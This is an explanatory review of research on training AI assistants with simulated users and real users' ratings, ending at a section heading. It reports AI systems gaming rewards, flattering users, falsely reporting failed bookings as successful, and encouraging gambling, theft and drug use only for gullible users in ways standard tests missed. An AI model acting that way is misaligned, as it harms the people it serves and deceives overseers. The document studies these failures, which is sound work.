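Suh and colleagues suggest that success on tasks with a correct answer depends mainly on the assistant's ability to solve the problem. A request for the area of a field usually contains everything the assistant needs, and training with a realistic simulated user won't make it better at multiplication. A short story depends much more on what the person wants, which may become clear only when they react to a draft. The choice of simulator therefore matters most for the work that is hardest to verify. However, the results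 comparing types of task come from AI judges, because the participants did only writing tasks.

A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from real users. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. When the simulator was a model role-playing a user, the win rate went from 61.3% to 60.0% with a newer 14-billion-parameter model, then to 63.3% with a 32-billion one. These changes could easily be noise. A stronger model writes more fluently, but not necessarily more like a hurried person with a half-formed request.

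Suh and colleagues did nearly as well without any simulator. They took real conversations, stopped them at each user message, had the policy write the next reply, and scored that reply alone. On WildBench, the resulting assistant beat every assistant trained with a role-play simulator and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons. WildBench suits this method because it also tests single replies. When simulated users carried on the conversation, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator was ahead by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100, a small gain for the extra computing.

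### Doing well with a familiar partner

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on later conversations, mostly with newer ChatGPT models. The table shows the judges' average scores out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-play | Real opening | Personality | Fine-tuned |
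|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, personality | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because cooperative users raise any assistant's score. The assistant trained with a plain role-play user scores within 0.2 points of the best when tested with that kind of user, but 9.6 points behind when tested with the fine-tuned user. A developer who tests an assistant only with the kind of user it trained with would miss the larger gap.

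The table also gives a reason to distrust the judges. With the fine-tuned user, they scored the plain role-play assistant 12 points above the untrained one, while real people had no preference between the two. The tasks differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But the same judges supplied the reward during training, so some of the 12 points may come from the assistant learning to satisfy the judges rather than people.

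Suh and colleagues also compared, turn by turn, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the one trained on role-play with real openings. With a role-playing model as the user, the gap between them stayed roughly flat. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, both assistants did worse in longer conversations, but the role-play one declined faster, so the gap grew. An awkward reply from the assistant draws an unfamiliar message from the user, which leads to another awkward reply. With real people, the assistant trained with the simulator also tended to win more often at later turns, but there were so few choices per turn that this is only a hint.

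### What role-playing models get wrong

Roboticists call the difference between practice in simulation and performance in the real world the *simulation-to-reality gap*. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for simulated customers in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start, and changed course without objecting when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. On an index out of 100 that combines behaviour, task success and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

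Simulated users make an agent look better than it is. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that the same agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real people and in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the customer.

Fine-tuning on real conversations doesn't automatically close the gap. UserLM-8B, a simulator built much like Suh and colleagues' simulator, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below nearly all the role-playing models in their main comparison. It learned from open-ended chats, but a τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed brief. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to struggle on τ-bench for the same reason.

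### Why did CollabLLM work?

CollabLLM also trained with a role-playing model, yet it did better than the untrained assistant with real users. Suh and colleagues took their plain role-play instructions from CollabLLM, so the wording of the prompt can't explain the different results, though several other things could.

| | CollabLLM | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion parameters |
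| Model playing the user | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen, 14 billion parameters |
| What the simulated user knew | The full reference solution | A short summary of the goal |
| Reward | Match with the reference, a length penalty and a score for interactivity | AI judges' score for helpfulness |
| What participants did | Worked with one assistant, then rated it | Chose between two replies at every turn |

The reward may be the most important difference. CollabLLM rewarded interactivity directly, and its simulated user could draw on a complete article, so good questions got informative answers. Suh and colleagues' rubric scores usefulness and clarity but doesn't score question-asking separately.

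The studies also reward different behaviour. In the side-by-side format, people judge a clarifying question immediately, before it can save any time, whereas the instructions in CollabLLM's study favoured a model that asks such questions.

The two results may not conflict much, because CollabLLM's lead in average ratings was small and Suh and colleagues' confidence interval doesn't rule out a small gain from role-play. A sensible next experiment would be to train assistants using CollabLLM's reward with each kind of simulator, then test them all in both kinds of study.

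### Rewarding the simulator for passing as a person

Newer projects also use reinforcement learning on the simulator itself, which raises the question of what to reward it for. Matching the message that a real user sent is too narrow, because the same person could have replied in many other ways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward messages that a judge can't tell from the real user's. An AI judge reads the user's earlier messages and two candidate replies, one real and one generated, and gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real one is more likely to be human) to 7 (the generated one is). The reward is

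$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

The cap at 5 exists because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to seem more human to the judge than the humans did.

Wang and colleagues also showed pairs of replies to 360 people and asked which one the real user had written. People picked the simulator's reply 57% of the time in chats with AI and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions. A perfect imitation should get 50%, though Wang and colleagues count the 57% as a success. Before this training, their model got 49% on chats. The reward is still higher for a 5 than for the midpoint of 4, so training may have led the simulator to exaggerate whatever makes a message look human. The benefit is clearer on Reddit, where the score rose from 41% to 50%. Wang and colleagues did not train an assistant with the simulator, so its value as a practice partner is unknown.

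### Following the course of a real conversation

A simulator can write convincing messages and still make unrealistic decisions. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between customers and businesses on a mobile app, where a conversation counts as a success if the customer leaves contact details. Real customers left them in 51.2% of conversations. When general-purpose models played the customers, the rate ranged from 5.8% to 79.7%, depending on the model.

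TRACER learns from real conversations that another model labelled turn by turn with the customer's level of interest. During reinforcement learning, the simulator gets a reward for reaching the same final level as the real customer and for following a similar path. Chen and colleagues compare the paths using *dynamic time warping*, which lets one sequence run faster or slower than the other. If a real customer's interest went 1, 1, 2, 4 and the simulated customer's went 1, 2, 4, matching the simulated 1 to both real 1s gives a distance of zero, and a separate penalty covers the missing turn. The method also adjusts the credit for each turn by how far the conversation strayed from the real path at that point and afterwards.

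The 7-billion-parameter version left contact details 50.5% of the time and matched the real customer's decision in 79.2% of conversations. Annotators shown a real and a simulated conversation picked the human one 49.5% of the time, compared with 61.8% before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also had people play the customer with seven assistants. The assistants ranked in nearly the same order with people as with TRACER when compared by how often the customer left contact details (a correlation of 0.955).

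This is good evidence for using the simulator to compare assistants in one narrow setting. Training assistants with it is still future work, and getting users to leave a phone number is a questionable training goal, because a policy could pursue it by pressuring people.

### A simulated user that also gives the marks

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the simulator also judges the assistant. Before each message, it writes a private note with its thoughts, a rating from 1 to 5, and whether it plans to complain. The note is meant to capture dissatisfaction that people feel but don't express, as when someone gets a poor answer and rephrases the question. Using the average rating as the assistant's reward removes the need for a separate judge and cuts the computing for a training run by 55%.

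The private notes are guesses that Google's Gemini model wrote from the transcripts, because WildChat doesn't record what its users were thinking. Naous and colleagues therefore checked the simulator's ratings against scores that real users had given in 909 existing conversations. The correlation was 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the simulator's size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-playing models. Even the higher correlations leave most of the variation in people's scores unexplained.

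The trained assistants were tested only on WildBench, with an AI judge. An assistant trained on the simulator's own ratings met 41.4% of the requirements, compared with 41.1% for one trained on an outside judge's scores of conversations with the same simulator. These results are effectively the same, so the main benefit of using the simulator's ratings is that it requires less computation.

Their experiment also supports fine-tuned simulators less strongly than Suh and colleagues' did. With an outside judge and real opening messages, the assistant trained with a role-playing simulator scored 39.8%, and the one trained with an ordinary fine-tuned simulator scored 40.6%. Suh and colleagues started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and found 37.8% and 42.9%. The two teams used different simulators and judges, but the size of the advantage isn't settled.

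### Coaching from the user's private thoughts

Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS, a simulated user, on conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and how they felt about the replies. They then rewarded it for showing 13 awkward but realistic habits when they fit the conversation, such as keeping a requirement secret, gradually changing the goal, or refusing to answer a clarifying question.

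In a test of an agent that succeeded with 63.6% of real people, simulators built to simulate users, including MIMESIS, produced success rates within 10.3 percentage points of that figure. The rates from off-the-shelf models were all at least 14.9 points off.

Phan and colleagues then used MIMESIS to train agents, with a coach that explains where a reply fell short:

1. The agent replies, and the simulator produces a private thought and its next message.
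2. A coaching model reads all of this and writes a short note on how the reply could have been better.
3. A copy of the agent reads the note and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word of the original reply.
4. Training reinforces words more strongly if the note makes them more likely.

The weight on each word $y$ is

$$g = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid H, h) - \log \pi(y \mid H)]\big)$$

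where $H$ is the conversation so far, including the reply up to that word, $h$ is the note, $\pi$ is the probability the agent gives the word, $\beta$ sets the sensitivity, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, a word whose probability rises from 20% to 60% gets a weight of 0.75, and one that falls from 60% to 20% gets 0.25. This gives feedback on individual words, whereas an ordinary score covers a much longer stretch of the conversation. The finished agent works without notes.

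Agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user averaged 26.1 across eight sets of tasks, while those trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5, or 31.1 with coaching. The order was the same with all nine simulated users in the test, none of which was used in training, so the agents probably hadn't just learned one simulator's quirks. But all nine were language models, and Suh and colleagues' role-play assistant also improved with every simulated user while real people saw no difference.

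### When the assistant changes

A simulator learns from how people responded to past assistants. As training changes the new assistant, it begins to produce replies that no one in the data received. Suh and colleagues warn that their simulator may respond unrealistically to these replies, and that the assistant can learn to exploit the errors. Their assistant still performed well with a simulator built from later chats, but that simulator, too, had learned from people talking to other models.

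*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi et al., 2026) shows how a simulator can fail to reflect an improvement in an assistant. Suppose an assistant can recommend one of two products. People buy the first 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A developer labels each conversation with its outcome and trains a simulator to act out the label, so half of the simulated users are assigned to buy. A new assistant always recommends the first product. Real people would buy 80% of the time, but the simulated users still buy 50% of the time, because their labels fixed the outcome before the assistant said anything.

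A label such as "frustrated" causes the same problem if the old assistant's bad answers caused the frustration. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend giving the simulator traits that a user would have before the conversation, such as low patience, or updating its mood at each turn based on what has happened so far. Suh and colleagues' summaries of what users wanted also come from whole conversations, so they may have some of this bias. The bias is probably milder there, since a person's goal usually depends less on the assistant than their mood does.

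Another precaution is to start from the middle of a real conversation and simulate only a turn or two, before errors build up. But the benefit of a clarifying question may take longer than that to appear, so training would reward the policy less for asking one. Developers could also let people use the partly trained assistant from time to time and retrain the simulator on their reactions, but this would bring back some of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid.

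*ConvApparel* (2026) proposes testing a simulator with an assistant that behaves differently from the ones in its training data. People get frustrated and complain more when they move from a good assistant to a bad one, and a valid simulator should show the same change. The reverse test is harder to run during training because nobody yet knows how people will react to an assistant better than any they have used.

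## Can people's own ratings and reactions serve as the reward?

Companies already use people's ratings and reactions as a reward in training. They work best when people soon find out whether the help was any good, as programmers do when they run the code. With personal advice, people often can't find out, and they tend to give higher ratings to an assistant that agrees with them.

One reason to use people's own ratings as the reward is that people have information an AI judge lacks. Suppose a tenant wants help with a letter about a broken boiler. An AI judge can assess whether the letter is clear and polite, but only the tenant knows that the landlord is also their uncle and that a row before Christmas would be worse than a cold flat. A week later, the tenant will also know whether the letter worked, which the judge can't tell from the text.

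Training on real reactions also avoids the errors of simulated users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Paid raters are real people too, but they follow a developer's guidelines, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that these raters may not share everyday users' priorities.

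### Learning from corrections

Few users praise a reply, but many say what they want changed. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Suh and colleagues also used. Only 1.25% of the messages expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.5% asked for another attempt and gave some idea of what to change. After the fifth turn, such requests made up 83% of messages.

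Jin and colleagues, who did the work at Meta, call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. One version turns corrections into training examples:

1. A language model reads a person's earlier conversations and writes a short profile of their preferences.
2. When the person asks for a change, the model rewrites its earlier reply accordingly.
3. A reward model throws out rewrites that score lower than the original, and another filter removes low-quality examples.
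4. Training with DPO makes the policy more likely to write the new reply and less likely to write the old one.

If someone keeps asking for statistics, for example, the policy should learn to include them from the start.

Another version covers requests with no follow-up. The policy writes 64 replies, a reward model scores them using the person's profile, and training favours the highest-scoring reply over the lowest. The reward is a prediction based on the person's past requests, not a rating they gave.

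Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on later conversations from 100 WildChat users. An AI judge compared the model's replies with ChatGPT's originals and estimated which the user would have preferred. The table shows how often the trained model won when it had the user's profile.

| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| Rewrites without the user's correction | 47.3% |
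| Rewrites guided by the correction | 54.9% |
| Reward model without the profile | 48.4% |
| Reward model with the profile | 52.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training that used no personal feedback. Corrections added 7.6 points and profiles 4.1. Ten people compared the trained models with the original Llama model and preferred the trained ones about 73% of the time, but they were judging excerpts from other people's conversations.

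Training on users' corrections raised the judge's overall score by 23.4 points when a reward model filtered the corrections, but by only 2.5 points without filtering, because users sometimes contradict themselves or ask for something harmful. Since the method relies on a reward model to select corrections, it is less independent of ordinary preference training than its name implies.

Corrections can be useful even when they contain little detail. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out where a mathematical solution went wrong, which a thumbs-down wouldn't show, but didn't explain how to fix it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

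### Training on programmers' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains on reactions from people at work. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

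$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Cursor's model should make a suggestion only if the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can release a new version and collect the data for the next update in about two hours.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) with fewer interruptions. Acceptance rate is still a proxy, since a policy could raise it by suggesting only the obvious, such as a closing bracket. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion, which should help.

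Cursor trains Composer, its agent for longer coding tasks, on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with real users, this training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The agent also became 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the drop in complaints. Jackson and colleagues describe the reward as noisy and say they need large batches of data to make progress.

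Composer also learned to exploit its reward by asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. CollabLLM was designed to correct the opposite problem, models that ask too few questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test, because people who are trying to get something done will complain. That seems right for programmers, who can see that they got a question instead of a fix, but less so for people who can't see what went wrong.

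### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues trained on a simpler signal, the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can put on a reply. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts.

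| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policy therefore learned to say goodbye, in one case to someone who had just said hello. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which made them worse collaborators.

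Before the reward model was used for training, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts. As in the example of the imaginary consultants rated on competence and charm, the measure ranked existing systems well, but training on it still produced behaviour that nobody wanted.

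Training on hearts also made the model more cheerful and led it to use more exclamation marks. But when Jin and colleagues examined the profiles of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% appeared to prefer a serious, professional tone and only 4.9% a casual, humorous one. The comparison is loose because the WildChat users and the people who gave hearts used different products, and a language model wrote the profiles. Still, hearts come mostly from people in the mood to give them, often in conversations about companionship, and a model trained on hearts will use the same tone with everyone else.

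### How many ratings does it take?

Even unbiased ratings are noisy. Suppose people truly prefer one assistant to another 58% of the time, which is about the lead that Suh and colleagues' best assistant had over the untrained one. To tell this from an even split, a developer needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42}}{0.58 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 300$$

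independent comparisons. The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real one. A preference of 52% would take about 4,900 comparisons.

Several choices by the same person aren't independent, because someone who likes short replies will tend to choose them each time. If each person makes five choices and the correlation between them is 0.2, the developer needs 1.8 times as many choices as if they were independent, or about 550 choices from 110 people.

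Training can use individual comparisons without first establishing which response people prefer overall. But if people prefer one response 58% of the time, 42% of individual comparisons push the policy toward the less preferred one.

Rare reactions are even less efficient. Han and colleagues tested each version of their model on a million prompts, which would produce about 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,097 for the version with the lower weight. The 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from 7 to 187 hearts. Reliably detecting a 10% increase would take about 1.6 million prompts per version. Their calculation treats reactions as independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

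A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect a great many ratings, but even a billion won't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for flattery.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

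The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers such ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes its changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding predicted thumbs-up to the reward can make training favour flattery, even if the primary reward stays in place. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.6 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. On the primary reward alone, the honest reply scores higher. If predicted thumbs-up is added with a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, at 1.15 to 1.1.

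OpenAI does not blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have contributed to the problem in combination. The experiment with hearts is better evidence about ratings because Han and colleagues varied only the weight on that one reward.

OpenAI's usual tests didn't stop the release. The new model generally did well on automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings had also been part of the reward, so the trial was a poor check on whether the model had learned to please people at their expense.

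Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, partly because of feedback from users, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. So people's reactions helped both to cause the problem and to expose it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over concerns like those of its testers, even when the trial with users goes well.

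### Advice that people rate highly

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026, *Science*) tested how flattering advice affects people. In its most realistic experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI for eight rounds. Half talked to a model that endorsed what they had done, and half to one that disapproved.

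People who got the endorsement felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in the dilemma of someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. In these experiments, endorsement made people feel 62% and 43% more in the right, and made them 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship.

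Participants also rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. Their trust was 6% to 9% higher in most comparisons, and they were about 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. Using any of these ratings as a reward would make the advice worse.

These findings have limits. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral adviser, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as support. In the live experiment, nobody established who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have deserved the endorsement. The study also measured what people intended to do about the conflict rather than what they did.

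In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic, and also with no special instructions. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version got 81.9% right, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

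About 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. People may therefore lower their ratings for disagreement more than they raise them for extra flattery, at least when the ordinary model is already fairly agreeable.

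An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. A reward based on the finished work would therefore not have clearly favored the accurate assistant, and one based on users' ratings would have penalized it.

### What Claude's users gave a thumbs-up

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns in ordinary use. They used AI classifiers to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really theirs, or acting against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with people who believed that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them.

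Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average for all three kinds of risk.

The ratings fell in some cases where there were signs that the risk had become real. The share of thumbs-up was below average when people seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. For example, some people sent a romantic message that Claude had written and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But people can't mark an assistant down for misleading them if they still believe what it told them, and the share stayed above average when they had apparently come to believe something false.

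These are correlations, so they don't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Anthropic also warns that people tend to rate conversations that were especially good or bad, so the sample may not represent ordinary users.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would favour the same behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the best reply from samples of increasing size. If it favoured disempowering replies, they should have become more common as the samples grew, but their frequency changed little.

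This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, possibly in part because of the training for honesty and harmlessness. But a reward model that neither rewards nor penalizes the problem won't fix it. The AI grader that labelled the replies was also inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small preference in either direction.

### Would longer-term satisfaction correct this?

People who regret sending a message soon stop liking the advice that led to it, so perhaps developers only need to ask for ratings later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

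*RLHS* (2025) supplies a theoretical argument for waiting. An immediate rating depends on what the person believes after the conversation, and the assistant may have shaped that belief. A later rating depends more on what happened:

$$V_{\text{now}} = E_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = E_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

Here $U(s)$ is how much the person values outcome $s$, $b$ is the person's own belief about the outcome, and $P$ is an estimate that doesn't rely on the assistant's assurances. Suppose an assistant wrongly assures someone that a shop probably has a spare part. If the person thinks the chance is 90% and having the part is worth 1, the advice seems worth 0.9. If the real chance is 20%, the advice is actually worth 0.2, and a wasted trip would give the person evidence that their estimate was too high.

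The paper proposes simulating the consequences and showing them to the evaluator before collecting feedback. It argues mathematically that hindsight generally reduces misalignment. A simulation is easy to imagine for the spare part, but for a quarrel between two sisters it would have to predict how the other sister would respond, and a wrong prediction would mislead the evaluator about the consequences.

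Real hindsight works when people discover the mistake and connect it to the advice. Programmers often do, and so did the people who regretted their messages. But time alone may not be enough. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. One group discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic AI, a second with a neutral AI, and a third with an AI that challenged them. A fourth group used no AI.

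People who used the sycophantic AI consistently found their conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one did. They also felt more understood, increasingly so over the three weeks. Yet they ended up slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They didn't spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an AI that so easily leaves people feeling understood makes friends and family seem worse by comparison, though their analysis can't prove this was the cause.

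In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say that their chosen AI understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI more often cited its objective advice. Nearly half chose an AI that wasn't sycophantic, so a single reward based on the majority's choice would also serve many people badly.

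Measuring whether people come back doesn't solve the problem, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the model that endorsed them. On Meta's chatbot, new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Han and colleagues took this as a reason to train on hearts, but people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely to give hearts and to return.

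Surveying only the users who stay would also distort the ratings. If 70 of 100 users stay and rate an assistant 8, while the 30 who leave would have rated it 3, the survey average is 8 but the average across all 100 users would be 6.5.

A better long-term measure would cover people's lives as well as the assistant. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, questions about the AI alone would have missed the drop in satisfaction with other people. But reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 390 people in each group, each using the assistant for weeks. Such a study is a reasonable way to compare two finished assistants, but its result can't be traced back to any particular reply.

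## What does a model learn when it can influence the person who scores it?

A model learns to influence the person when that raises the score more easily than doing the job well. In simulations from 2024, models trained on users' ratings told people that failed bookings had gone through and encouraged drug use among the few users who would reward them for it. It is much less clear how often this happens with real people and current models, and critics have found serious faults in a much-cited experiment with human evaluators.

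Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error. If it reports the error, the annoyed customer gives it a 3. If it reports success, the customer is pleased and gives it an 8. There is no ticket in either case. The false report changed only what the customer believed and how they felt, but the rating depends on both. Let $q$ be the quality of the help and $m$ the person's state of mind after reading the reply. A small change to the reply then changes the rating $r$ by about

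$$\Delta r \approx \frac{\partial r}{\partial q}\,\Delta q + \frac{\partial r}{\partial m}\,\Delta m$$

The first term comes from better help and the second from persuasion. The trainer records only the total, so a point gained by persuading reinforces a reply as strongly as a point gained by helping.

A unit test has no second term, because persuasion can't change its result. The test may be incomplete, but a developer who notices can add the missing case and rerun all the old solutions. The customer won't correct their score of 8 until they reach the airport, and may never correct it.

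### Four ways to earn a thumbs-up

Feedback is *gameable* if a model can raise it by influencing the person who gives it rather than by doing better. To find out what a model learns from such feedback, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. They repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising:

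1. The policy talks to simulated users, each in a different situation.
2. A language model playing the user rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO, a training method that needs only good and bad examples rather than matched pairs, makes the first kind of reply more likely and the second kind less likely.

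They did this in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encouragement to gamble, steal, take drugs and so on | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking failed, which the user can't see | To report success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Later replies, if the user tried something harmful and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
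| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the idea clever and advised the pharmacist to keep a close eye on the inventory.

The original model had behaved well except in some of the advice conversations, yet the harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. The policy's replies vary at random, and KTO reinforces the ones that please the user more, so no elaborate search is needed to find this behaviour. Behaviour learned in one setting could also carry over to another. A model trained only on the advice conversations consistently lied about bookings.

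Williams and colleagues also had a model trained on therapy conversations write private notes before replying. In these notes, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although it had not been trained with such notes. For a man three days off methamphetamine, it concluded that a small dose would help him keep his job. Someone checking the notes for bad intentions would rarely have found any. However, the prompt pressed the model very hard to explain its motives, and written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply.

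### Two users in a hundred

Most people who ask a therapist about their gambling probably don't want to be told to keep gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users. The policy could see background notes on each user, suggesting that some were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the rest made their own decisions. Only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that group was 2% of users, the policy learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice.

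The size of the gullible group matters little if the policy can identify its members. Suppose the 2% of users who are gullible rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while the others rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 7. A policy that can't tell them apart would lower the average rating by 4.8 points if it switched from sound advice to encouragement for everyone. A policy that can tell them apart can encourage only the gullible users, which raises the average from 6.94 to 7.04. Nobody else's ratings fall, so training reinforces this behaviour. The developer sees a slightly higher average rating and no change in 98% of conversations.

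Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When 2% of users were gullible, there was no difference. The tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a developer would have to check conversations like those used in training to find it.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. That is well below 2%, and a vulnerable person won't necessarily reward bad advice. But Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading as the group got smaller, and one in 300 is still a lot of conversations for a popular chatbot.

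### Safety data and AI filters

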